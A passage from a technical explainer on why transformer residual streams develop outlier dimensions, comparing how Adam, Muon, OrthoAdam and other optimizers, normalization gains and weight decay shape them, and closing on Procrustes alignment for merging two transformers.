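| Muon | sets all nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix to 1 | yes | 0.00 |
| Shampoo | rescales the gradient using sums of past $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ | yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | takes the sign of each entry of a mix of past and current gradients | no | 0.42 |
| Signum | takes the sign of each entry of the momentum | no | 0.45 |
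| RMSProp | divides each gradient entry by its own recent size | no | 0.53 |
| Adafactor | like Adam, but estimates squared gradients from row and column averages | no | 0.54 |
| Adam | divides each entry of the averaged gradient by its own recent size | no | 0.57 |

Scalar-Adam removes Adam's dependence on the basis with a small change, dividing every coordinate by the same number. The squares of the entries of $(3,1)$ average 5, and so do those of the rotated gradient, so both gradients are divided by $\sqrt5$. This keeps the gradient's direction in either basis, and the step size still adapts.

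The hidden matrix in the experiment was $40\times40$ but had rank 3, so it was the product of a $40\times3$ and a $3\times40$ matrix. The training data were 462 random weighted sums of its 1,600 entries. Infinitely many matrices fit these sums, and every optimizer found one with almost no training loss. The error is the distance between the matrix found and the hidden matrix, relative to the hidden matrix's size. Every run of an equivariant optimizer had a lower error than every run in the other group, with a worst error of 0.313 compared with the other group's best of 0.337.

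Whether an optimizer is equivariant follows from the algebra of its update rule, but its error also depends on other properties. Singh also tested a version of Adam that shares the average squared gradient within each row of $U$ and $V$. This restores equivariance but keeps different step sizes for different rows, and it closed only about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Another equivariant rule had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. Signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed over a longer run.

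A more direct test compared two transformations that moved the starting weights by almost the same distance. After a signed permutation, Adam ended at the same product $UV^\top$ up to rounding error. After a general rotation, the product differed by about 33 percent of its size, averaged over 48 runs. Gradient descent and scalar-Adam reached the same product in both cases. The rotation did not systematically raise or lower Adam's error, because the random starting weights had no preferred direction and so no basis could be best on average.

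### Two copies of one transformer

A shared rotation of a head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ likewise leaves a transformer's function unchanged. Singh used this to build pairs of transformers that had different starting weights but computed the same function. The models had two layers with four heads each and learned to add numbers modulo 47. Singh trained both models in each pair on the same data with the same optimizer. An equivariant optimizer should keep their outputs equal.

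Computers round numbers, so the copies drift apart slightly even with an equivariant optimizer. To measure this, Singh trained an unrotated control copy with its weights randomly changed by about $10^{-7}$. After one Adam step, the rotated copy's outputs differed from the original's by 0.36 percent, about 10,000 times as much as the control's did. After 1,500 steps, the difference was 77 percent for the rotated copy and 0.0016 percent for the control.

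The products $W_Q^\top W_K$, which do not depend on the basis, differed between the two copies by 56 percent on average after training, so Adam had learned different heads, not the same heads in different coordinates. The two copies still did about equally well on held-out sums.

With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated copies stayed within rounding error of the originals. Muon's rotated copy drifted far from the original late in training, but so did its control copy, which suggests numerical instability rather than a failure of equivariance. In six-layer models, including one trained on text, Adam's rotated copies again separated from the originals at the first step.

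On text, Singh also tried to undo the difference by rotating each head to match its counterpart as closely as possible, then averaging the two models' weights. With Adam, the averaged model's loss was 0.052 nats higher than the mean loss of the two models. With gradient descent, the same procedure did not raise the loss. The increase with Adam is small compared with the 1.72 nats for two models from unrelated starting weights, but no rotation of the heads can remove it, because the products of their weight matrices differ between the two models.

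These experiments concern rotations inside factored matrices and attention heads. Singh did not measure outliers in the residual stream, but the same algebra applies there, because rotating the stream rotates the gradient but not Adam's squared gradient. In the Muon transformer experiments, as is standard, Adam updated the embeddings and output matrix, while Muon updated the other matrices. Unlike rotating a head, rotating the stream changes the embeddings, so a transformer trained with this combination is not equivariant under stream rotations, although Muon itself is.

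### Training Adam in a rotated basis

In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues tested whether Adam benefits from the ordinary axes or just reaches a different solution in another basis. They changed the basis that Adam uses without changing the network. At each step they rotated the gradient, used Adam to compute an update from the rotated gradient, and rotated the update back. SGD would train exactly as it does without the rotation. The rotation need not be a symmetry of the network, and it can mix weights from different layers.

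A full rotation matrix for 124 million weights would be too large to store, so the researchers shuffled the weights into blocks and applied one smaller random rotation to every block. Larger blocks made no further difference to the results.

When Maes and colleagues rotated all the weights together, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained 16 percent more slowly, and a small vision transformer 96 percent more slowly. ResNet-50, which has no attention heads, hardly slowed down. Even without rotation, Adam has no great advantage over SGD on such networks, and the researchers suggest that it gains little from the original axes of these networks.

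Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-2 trained much more slowly with rotated Adam. Rotated Adam even did worse than a rotation-equivariant variant in which all weights share one average squared gradient, much as in scalar-Adam. So in a random basis, separate step sizes were worse for this model than a single shared one. Their results for image networks are less clear-cut than the ResNet-50 result. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, rotation raised Adam's training loss after 20 epochs from 0.036 to 0.049, which was still lower than SGD's loss of 0.072.

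A loss with two weights shows how the basis can matter. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$, which curves 100 times as strongly along $x$ as along $y$. Adam can take a suitable step for each weight separately. After a 45-degree rotation, the matrix of second derivatives changes from

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}50.5&49.5\\49.5&50.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

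Both weights now have the same curvature, and the steep and flat directions lie between the axes, where separate step sizes don't help. The sum of the absolute values of the entries rises from 101 to 200. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on Adam's convergence that depends on how large this sum can become. In a quadratic test problem with 1,000 weights, a strong rotation raised Adam's loss after 100 steps from 0.00002 to 0.00254. For GPT-2, they estimated that the sum was about six times as large with rotated Adam as with ordinary Adam.

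The sum doesn't fully predict how fast Adam trains. Maes and colleagues also tried rotating only within groups of weights that lead into the same neuron. This increased the sum but did not slow training, and GPT-2 even improved slightly. Rotating within groups of weights that leave the same neuron did slow training. Adam trained fastest in a basis computed from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient, so the ordinary axes, though better than random ones, are not the best available.

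Neither study tested the rotations that matter for the residual stream. A stream rotation applies the same $R$ to the weights into each neuron in the reading matrices and to the weights out of each neuron in the writing matrices, and it never mixes weights from different layers. We therefore can't infer from the slowdown under a global rotation how much Adam relies on the stream's own coordinates. The slowdown may come largely from mixing weights whose gradients differ in size, since global rotation made the averages of squared gradients more alike, leaving Adam less to adapt to.

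### Why dependence on the axes does not predict outliers

If an optimizer is not equivariant, rotating the starting point does not simply rotate the result. This alone doesn't determine how the coordinates will be affected, and their values could even be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. A basis can matter without large values along it, as in Bird's autoencoders, whose activations sometimes avoided the privileged axes.

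Adam's first step works against outliers. Even if one entry of the gradient for the output bias $b_{\text{out}}$ is 1,000 times as large as the others, Adam changes every entry of $b_{\text{out}}$ by about $\eta$. If half the changes are positive and half negative, the kurtosis of this update is only 1.

Over many steps, the same division can have the opposite effect. Suppose one coordinate's gradient is always 0.01, while another's alternates between $+1$ and $-1$. For the first coordinate, both the average gradient and the root of the average square are 0.01, so Adam moves it by $\eta$ each step. After 1,000 steps it has moved $1000\eta$, compared with $10\eta$ under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate. The second coordinate barely moves, because its average gradient is close to zero. A weak but persistent gradient can therefore make a coordinate grow large under Adam. But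 if most coordinates had persistent gradients, most would grow, so none would stand out.

In small transformers, Singh found that the change in a head's query-key product had an effective rank of 17.1 with Adam and 12.3 with SGD. Effective rank estimates how many singular directions share the change, so Adam's updates were more spread out. The effects of Adam that Singh measured are not outliers either.

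Adam treats all axes alike, so it can't by itself determine which coordinates become outliers. With random starting weights, every residual stream coordinate has the same chance. A few can end up far larger than the rest only if some process in training amplifies small early differences between them, and Adam's lack of rotation equivariance doesn't guarantee that such a process exists.

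## What produces the outlier dimensions

Three parts of training handle the residual stream one coordinate at a time. Computers round every number separately, most normalization layers multiply each coordinate by its own gain, and Adam computes a separate step size for each weight. Any of these could explain why outliers lie along coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues tested all three in 2023 on a model with 200 million parameters.

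One experiment tested whether normalization causes the outliers by replacing LayerNorm with a single-scale variant of RMSNorm, which acts the same in every rotated basis. The loss didn't change, and the residual stream's kurtosis was about as high as before, or slightly higher. Outliers can therefore form without LayerNorm's per-coordinate gains or mean subtraction.

### Training with rotations inside the network

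To test rounding, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built into them. In the "shared rotation" model, every block applies the same rotation $R$ when it reads from the stream and $R^\top$ when it writes to it. If $\tilde x$ is the stream that this model stores and $F$ is a block without its normalization, the update is

$$\tilde x\;\leftarrow\;\tilde x+R^\top F\big(N(R\tilde x)\big).$$

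Now multiply both sides by $R$ and write $x$ for $R\tilde x$:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+F\big(N(x)\big).$$

This is the ordinary model with its residual stream stored in different coordinates. The same weights give the same loss in both networks, and therefore the same gradients and Adam steps. In exact arithmetic, two runs with the same starting weights and data would be identical. In practice they can differ only in rounding, because the computer stores the stream and adds the blocks' outputs in different coordinates.

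The shared-rotation model tests whether numerical precision causes the outliers, not whether Adam does. If rounding in the stored stream caused them, they would lie along the axes of $\tilde x$, but Elhage and colleagues found a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 there. In $R\tilde x$, the coordinates that the blocks' weight matrices use, the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. The test is incomplete because the matrix products inside the blocks still round numbers in the $R\tilde x$ coordinates.

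The "independent rotations" model uses a different random rotation for every read and every write. A change of variables can cancel one of these rotations but not the rest. Suppose a matrix $W_k$ reads the stream through the rotation $R_k$. It acts on the stream as $W_kR_k$, so the model can still represent the same functions. But the optimizer updates $W_k$. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the product $W_kR_k$, the gradient with respect to $W_k$ is $GR_k^\top$, and an update rule $\Phi$ changes the product by

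$$\Phi(GR_k^\top)\,R_k.$$

This equals $\Phi(G)$ when the update rule is rotation-equivariant, so the rotations then make no difference. Adam is not rotation-equivariant, so the independent-rotations model is equivalent to an ordinary transformer in which Adam works in a different basis for each matrix. Coordinate 17 of one layer's output matrix and coordinate 17 of the next layer's input matrix no longer correspond to the same direction in the stream.

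In this model the outliers nearly vanished. The stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, and the inputs to the feed-forward layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. After about a billion tokens of training, the model's loss was within noise of the ordinary model's. A single layer can apparently produce a small effect in its own basis, but large outliers form only when many layers share the same axes.

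Elhage and colleagues took the unchanged loss as evidence against the precision hypothesis, since a model that relied on its axes for accurate arithmetic should have performed worse. The outliers could still be a harmless side effect of rounding inside the layers, because independent rotations separate the bases for rounding as well as for Adam. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only tentatively, because it was the strongest remaining basis-dependent operation, and acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible.

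### Replacing Adam

A more direct test is to train the same model with a different optimizer. In one experiment, a transformer with 12 million parameters learned to write short children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. The residual stream's excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model.

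Training with SGD involves rounding too, so this result makes rounding alone an unlikely cause. It also shows that a model can reach the same loss without outliers, at least at this size.

Kaul and colleagues compared more optimizers in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also varied the normalization and the softmax, including a modified version of their own whose attention weights can sum to less than one. The SGD runs in the table lasted eight times as long as the others.

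| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | modified | 26.5 | 244.7 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | modified | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
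| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | standard | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | modified | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 26.6 | 188.4 |

RMSProp divides each gradient entry by its recent size, as Adam does, but does not average the gradient. The kurtosis of 70 under RMSProp suggests that the division is enough to produce outliers. SGD without momentum trained poorly, so its low kurtosis is weak evidence. SGD with momentum is more convincing because it reached a lower perplexity than Adam. Its kurtosis of 5.0 is a little high for an equivariant optimizer, so something else in that run probably distinguished the coordinates slightly.

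### How OrthoAdam works

Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed without its outliers. For each weight matrix, the optimizer draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ at the start of training and keeps it fixed. At every step it flattens the matrix's gradient into a vector $g$, runs Adam on $\bar g=Qg$ and rotates the resulting update back with $Q^\top$, much as Maes and colleagues did for all the weights at once. The network contains no rotations, so the trained model runs like any other.

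This might prevent outliers because a weak but persistent gradient no longer gets an outsized step. Consider again a weight with a steady gradient of 0.01, which ordinary Adam moves by a full learning rate $\eta$ each step. Suppose the gradients of all the other weights in its matrix jump between $+1$ and $-1$ at random. A dense random rotation spreads all the gradients over all the rotated coordinates, so each coordinate of $\bar g$ has a typical size of about 1, mostly from the noisy weights, and Adam divides every coordinate by roughly the same number. After the rotation back, the weight with the steady gradient moves by only about $0.01\eta$. OrthoAdam thus behaves much like scalar-Adam within each matrix.

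In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 on the first token and from 352 to 3.0 on the other tokens. Perplexity was essentially unchanged. The baseline used the standard softmax, so the larger reduction, on the first token, is not due to OrthoAdam alone.

Kaul and colleagues tested OrthoAdam without the softmax change in their 130-million-parameter models. In GPT-2, it reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 142 to 20, but on the first token only from 515 to 446. In a Llama-style model of the same size, it barely changed kurtosis on later tokens, which went from 170.0 to 169.5 and fell to 6.9 only when they changed the softmax too. They describe the first token's dominance in attention and the outliers as unrelated, but these figures suggest that the two interact.

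Adam's basis alone cannot easily explain the Llama-style result or the GPT-2 run with OrthoAdam, a single-scale RMSNorm and the standard softmax, which had a kurtosis of 323. The softmax acts on attention scores, which do not change when the stream rotates, so it cannot favour a stream coordinate. OrthoAdam should not favour one either if $Q$ is uniformly random. Rotating the stream by $T$ turns the gradient $g$ into $Tg$, and $QT^\top$ is as likely to be drawn as $Q$. Every rotated copy of the trained network would therefore be equally likely, and the kurtosis would be near 3.

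One possible explanation is that $Q$ is not uniformly random in practice. A feed-forward output matrix in GPT-2 Small has about 2.4 million entries, so a full $Q$ for it would have 2.4 million rows and columns. No ordinary computer can store a matrix that large. Any $Q$ that fits in memory must have a simpler structure, which could leave a weak preference for the original axes. The standard softmax might then turn this weak preference into large values on the first token. The comparisons do not test this explanation.

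### Does normalization break the symmetry?

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, removed normalization, after first confirming that outliers can form without its learned parameters. In a 130-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, outliers formed with every type of normalization they tried. The variant with no learned parameters had the highest kurtosis.

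Deleting the normalization layers without other changes makes training unstable, so He et al. built the Outlier Protected block. It multiplies each block's output by a small factor so that the stream does not grow too fast with depth. It also normalizes queries and keys inside the attention heads, which keeps the attention weights from collapsing onto single tokens. An optional scale factor keeps the inputs to the feed-forward nonlinearity at a normal size. At 1.2 billion parameters, models with the new block and models with a pre-norm block both reached a perplexity of 13.9.

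The paper reports that kurtosis fell by up to four orders of magnitude. This figure needs some care, because He and colleagues define kurtosis differently. They first compute the root mean square $s_j$ of each coordinate over a batch of tokens, and then

$$\text{Kurt}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and $d$ when only one is nonzero. Its ratio between two models therefore cannot exceed $d$, which is only a few thousand at this scale, so the claimed reduction of four orders of magnitude cannot be a ratio of these values. The reduction is still large. In models with 7 billion parameters, kurtosis exceeded 600 with pre-norm blocks, averaged over layers, and peaked below 10 with the new block.

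In a randomly rotated stream, this version of kurtosis lies between about 1, when the tokens' vectors point in many directions, and 3, when they all point the same way. This range helps interpret the experiment in which He and colleagues varied both the block and the optimizer in models with 125 million parameters. SOAP, the alternative to AdamW, runs Adam in a basis computed from past gradients. This basis rotates with the stream, so in principle SOAP does not favour the stream's own axes.

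| Block | Kurtosis with AdamW | Kurtosis with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 |

AdamW can produce basis-aligned values without any normalization of the stream, as the kurtosis of 12.0 in the lower left shows. Normalization makes these values much more extreme, with a kurtosis of 61.4. Changing the optimizer lowered kurtosis by a factor of 10 to 12 with either block, and changing the block lowered it by a factor of 4 to 5 with either optimizer. He and colleagues conclude that the extreme outliers of large language models come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that adapt each weight separately.

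An identity in their paper helps explain the interaction. Put the stream vectors of $n$ tokens in the rows of a matrix $X$, and scale it so that the average squared entry is 1. The matrices $XX^\top$ and $X^\top X$ have the same sum of squared entries, and writing out that sum gives

$$n^2d\cdot\text{Kurt}+\sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{a,b}(x_a\cdot x_b)^2.$$

When different tokens have similar vectors, the right-hand side grows, so the left-hand side must also grow, through either kurtosis or correlations between coordinates.

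If two tokens in two dimensions both have the vector $(1,1)$, all four dot products are 2, and the right-hand side is 16. Kurtosis is 1 and contributes 8 on the left, and the correlations contribute the other 8. If both tokens have the vector $(\sqrt2,0)$ instead, the right-hand side is still 16, but kurtosis is 2 and accounts for all of it. A 45-degree rotation turns one case into the other without changing the dot products. Similarity between tokens therefore makes outliers possible, but it cannot explain why they align with an axis.

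He and colleagues measured kurtosis and the cosine similarity between tokens while training a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters. The layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8, and the two peaks came at similar times. The link depended on the optimizer, as one would expect if the optimizer determines which of the two terms on the left grows.

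### Why normalization favours large values

Dividing by the root mean square also favors long token vectors. If a token's stream vector grows by a factor of 10, the normalized vector stays the same, so the next block computes almost the same thing. But the gradient flowing back through the normalization layer shrinks by a factor of 10. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, checked this relation on the token that attracts surplus attention. When they removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient's length times the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest coordinate also kept the product in this range, and changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent.

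A vector's root mean square is the same in every rotated basis, so dividing by it can favour long vectors but not vectors along an axis. Without per-coordinate gains, normalization can therefore only amplify an existing alignment with an axis.

Outliers can also shrink when a model gains an operation that privileges the stream's axes. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which applies a tanh-like function to each coordinate of the stream. This privileges the stream's axes as clearly as ReLU privileges hidden neurons, but the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, at nearly the same perplexity. DynamicTanh is bounded and does not divide by the length of the token's vector, so a few huge coordinates can no longer suppress the others. An extra RMSNorm on each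 block's output, which limits how much a block can add to the stream, reduced the largest activation to 520.

Per-coordinate gains, by contrast, distinguish axes whatever the optimizer does. In the comparison by Kaul and colleagues, a model trained with OrthoAdam and a single scale had a kurtosis of 3, and restoring the gains raised it to 381. This suggests that gains can break the symmetry in place of Adam, but the imperfect randomness of $Q$ makes the result hard to interpret. An experiment with Muon avoids that problem.

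### Removing every coordinate-wise operation

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) set out to train a normal-sized model with no outliers. They made three changes to a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, including replacing Adam with Muon for the weight matrices and replacing RMSNorm's per-coordinate gains with a single scale.

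The third change is to the embeddings, which Park and colleagues still trained with Adam because Muon is slow on such large matrices. They added two learned matrices, both initialised as orthogonal, one between the embeddings and the stream and the other before the unembedding. Adam may then favour the axes of the embedding table, but those are no longer the axes of the stream. This applies the idea behind the independent rotations only where Adam remains. After training, the extra matrices can be multiplied into the embeddings, so the finished model has the usual form.

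They tested combinations of the three changes on 100 billion tokens.

| Optimizer | Single-scale RMSNorm | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | no | no | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | no | no | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | no | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | yes | no | 66.69 |
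| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | yes | yes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam for the weight matrices alone barely helped. Keeping Adam on the embeddings left an excess kurtosis of 67, even with a single-scale RMSNorm. Using Muon throughout but keeping RMSNorm's per-channel gains left an excess kurtosis of 361. Only the model with neither Adam nor per-channel gains reached 0.04, as the theory predicts when nothing distinguishes the residual stream's axes.

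The full combination also kept kurtosis low throughout a training run of one trillion tokens, which took about 2 percent longer than with Adam. After conversion to 4 bits, this model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The model still had attention sinks, so a head can put its surplus attention on the first token without a massive activation in the residual stream.

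The design does not separate the optimizer's contribution from that of the architectural changes, which *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out is necessary. Doing so would require a model trained with Adam that has both the single-scale RMSNorm and the embedding projection. If that model had no outliers, Muon would be unnecessary. Earlier experiments make this unlikely, because Adam produced outliers in single-scale models in both the 2023 study and the study by Kaul and colleagues, whose largest model also had 1.4 billion parameters. However, neither study used the projection.

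Park and colleagues also used QuaRot to rotate the Adam-trained model after training. Its 4-bit perplexity fell from 14,476 to 16.6, close to the 14.4 of the outlier-free model after the same rotation. Most of the quantization damage in the Adam model therefore came from large values being aligned with the axes, which a rotation can undo without retraining.

A model that performs well at 4 bits may still have large outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with different optimizers and compared them at equal loss. They measured outliers by the ratio of a vector's largest absolute entry to its median one. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, but after 4-bit rounding the largest model trained with Shampoo averaged 63.9 percent on three tests, while the one trained with Muon averaged 47.8 percent. The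 ratio measures the error in a single layer but does not measure how errors accumulate through the network.

Shampoo's high ratio is surprising because its update rule is mathematically equivariant to rotation. A likely reason is that these models follow OLMo 2, which normalizes each block's output with per-coordinate gains before adding it to the residual stream. Those gains cannot be folded into a later matrix, so the stream has a privileged basis under any optimizer.

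### Learning rate and weight decay

Vlassis et al. found that a higher learning rate increased the ratio of the largest entry to the median with all six optimizers they tested. He et al. saw the same with AdamW. In their setting, lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing convergence. They also expanded the change in kurtosis from one training step in powers of the learning rate, and found that most of the increase came from the higher-order terms. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 makes a term proportional to its square about 11 times smaller, which is consistent with the strong effect on outliers.

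The pattern does not hold for every measure. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, the largest activation rose from 1,447 to 3,818 as the learning rate increased from 0.000075 to 0.0003, but fell to 2,723 at 0.0012. The largest activation can fall while other measures of outliers rise, and these models also differ in size and architecture.

Another relevant setting is $\epsilon$, the small constant Adam adds to the denominator of its update. For a steady gradient $g$, Adam's step is roughly $\eta g/(|g|+\epsilon)$. When $g=10^{-7}$, raising $\epsilon$ from the usual $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ shrinks the step from $0.91\eta$ to $0.01\eta$, so small gradients no longer get full-sized steps. He and colleagues found that this larger $\epsilon$ reduced outliers. In a 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, it lowered peak kurtosis from above 600 to below 10, but training became significantly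 slower.

The study by McClendon and colleagues gives a more detailed picture of how Adam maintains large values. They looked at the weights $w$ that write to one stream coordinate. AdamW changes them by

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta\,(\tilde g+\lambda w),$$

where $\tilde g$ is Adam's step before multiplication by the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The squared length of $w$ then changes by about $-2\eta(w\cdot\tilde g+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2)$ per step, if one ignores terms in $\eta^2$. The weights grow as long as

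$$-\frac{w\cdot\tilde g}{\lVert w\rVert^2}>\lambda.$$

In Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, $\lambda$ was 0.01. For the large coordinates, the left-hand side was about 0.0001 with the raw gradient in place of $\tilde g$, so weight decay would have shrunk the weights. With Adam's division by the root of the average squared gradient, it exceeded 0.01, so the weak but persistent gradient could outweigh the decay. For random coordinates, it remained near zero.

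The same balance predicts how large the values become. If the activation's size $m$ is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$ and the left-hand side falls as $c/m^2$, growth stops when $c/m^2=\lambda$, so the peak is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$. Quadrupling weight decay should therefore halve the peak. McClendon and colleagues trained 51-million-parameter models with different values of $\lambda$ and measured an exponent of about $-0.51$, close to the predicted $-0.5$. However, they chose the form $c/m^2$ to fit these measurements, so the agreement is not an independent test. Sun and colleagues found an effect in the same direction at 7 billion parameters: turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275.

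The balance explains the rise and the peak but not the later decline. In the small model, the length of $w$ kept growing from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation shrank, so each unit of weight produced less activation. The cause of this change is unknown.

### From one layer to a fixed coordinate

Sun and colleagues traced the abrupt appearance of massive activations in trained models to one or two early feed-forward layers, such as the second layer of Llama 2 7B. These layers are gated, so each hidden neuron multiplies two projections of its input $u$, one of which first passes through the gate's activation function. For the tokens that produce massive activations, this function is nearly linear, and in the responsible neurons both projections are along almost the same direction $s$. The neuron's output is then roughly proportional to $(s\cdot u)^2$, so doubling $s\cdot u$ quadruples the output.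 Large weights in $W_{\text{out}}$ pass the result to a few stream coordinates, which rise together because they depend on the same $s$.

The first token is especially likely to trigger this mechanism because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always 1, so each head applies the same linear map to it in every text. More than 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. The gated layer makes the mechanism efficient but is not essential. With linear layers in place of the feed-forward layers, the largest activation still reached 688, though it built up gradually over several layers.

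In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that normalization gains assist this step. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector lies mostly along coordinates with large gains, so RMSNorm enlarges it more than the other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward layer then amplifies it much further. Their ablations suggest that the feed-forward weights are the main source of this growth and that the gains control its size.

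These accounts explain how a trained network produces a large vector, but not why the vector lies along one or two axes. A rotated copy of the network could produce an equally long vector spread across many axes. Training must have concentrated the neurons' output weights on a few coordinates, and how it does so is only partly known.

The outlier coordinates differ between training runs and are settled early in training. Three runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds had no coordinate in common among their top three. In the run that McClendon and colleagues followed most closely, the final top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Between step 16,000 and the end, these three coordinates' share of the first token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent as the other large coordinates faded.

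Nobody has yet shown how the small random differences at the start of training grow into this ranking. Adam's division helps a coordinate with a persistent gradient, but it does not explain why only a few coordinates out of hundreds acquire one. McClendon and colleagues measured massive activations, so their results do not show that outlier dimensions on ordinary tokens grow in the same way. These comparisons also lack a test with scalar-Adam, which would remove only the differences in step size between weights.

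It is also unclear why some coordinates survive the later competition and others collapse. The two groups had overlapping values of the growth measure, so it did not predict which coordinates would last. Some surviving coordinates had negative values on held-out text, which under the growth condition means their weights should have been shrinking.

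## Aligning the weights of two transformers

Averaging two networks weight by weight makes sense only if each position plays the same role in both, so it is a demanding test of whether two training runs share coordinates. The two-neuron network from the swapping example outputs 20 for the input $(1,3)$. If we average it with a copy of itself in which the neurons have changed places, both neurons end up with incoming weights $(1,0)$ and outgoing weight 3.5, and the output drops to 7. If we swap the copy's neurons back before averaging, the output stays at 20.

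For two trained networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the usual measure is the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss on the straight line between them:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\lambda L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

(Some papers subtract the plain mean of the two losses, which makes little difference when the losses are similar.) Networks trained from different seeds usually have a high barrier between them. To align them, we look for a function-preserving transformation of network B that lowers the barrier. The transformation can change the loss of the mixtures but not B's own loss.

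### What can correspond to what

The symmetries derived earlier determine which correspondences are possible. The last column gives the number of choices in a small vision transformer that Theus and colleagues used, with 6 layers, 256 stream coordinates, 8 heads and 512 hidden neurons per layer. (A vision transformer processes patches of an image as its tokens.)

| Part | Possible correspondence | Number of choices |
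|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | one rotation for the whole network | 32,640 free parameters |
| Whole heads | a permutation in each layer | $8!$ per layer |
| Inside a head | two invertible matrices | 2,048 free parameters per head |
| Hidden neurons | a permutation in each layer | $512!$ per layer |

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* cites an earlier proof that, except for a negligible set of weights, two attention layers without rotary encoding compute the same function only if reordering the heads and applying invertible maps inside them turns one layer into the other. The paper's own theorem covers layers with rotary encoding, where fewer invertible maps on the queries and keys preserve the function. No comparable theorem exists for a whole deep transformer.

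It is easy to overlook the maps inside heads, because they leave no trace in a head's behaviour. Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, give an example with two heads that have identical attention scores. The second head's query matrix is $c$ times the first's, and its key matrix is the first's divided by $c$. Averaging the query matrices and the key matrices separately multiplies the scores by

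$$\frac{(1+c)(1+1/c)}{4},$$

which is 1.56 for $c=4$. With $c=-1$ it is zero, so the averaged head spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens, although the two original heads agreed perfectly.

### Fitting the stream, the heads and the neurons

The procedure that Theus and colleagues use starts by comparing weights, without any data. After folding in the gains and the mean, collect every vector through which network A touches the stream: the columns of its writing matrices and the rows of its reading matrices. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $S_A$, and do the same for B. Rotating B's stream turns $S_B$ into $RS_B$, so the best rotation minimizes

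$$\lVert S_A-RS_B\rVert^2,$$

the sum of squared differences between entries. This is a Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Rotations keep lengths, so only the overlap between $S_A$ and $RS_B$ depends on $R$. If the singular value decomposition of $S_AS_B^\top$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, with singular values $\sigma_k$, the overlap is

$$\sum_k\sigma_k\,(U^\top RV)_{kk}.$$

No entry of the rotation $U^\top RV$ can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when this matrix is the identity, which gives $R=UV^\top$.

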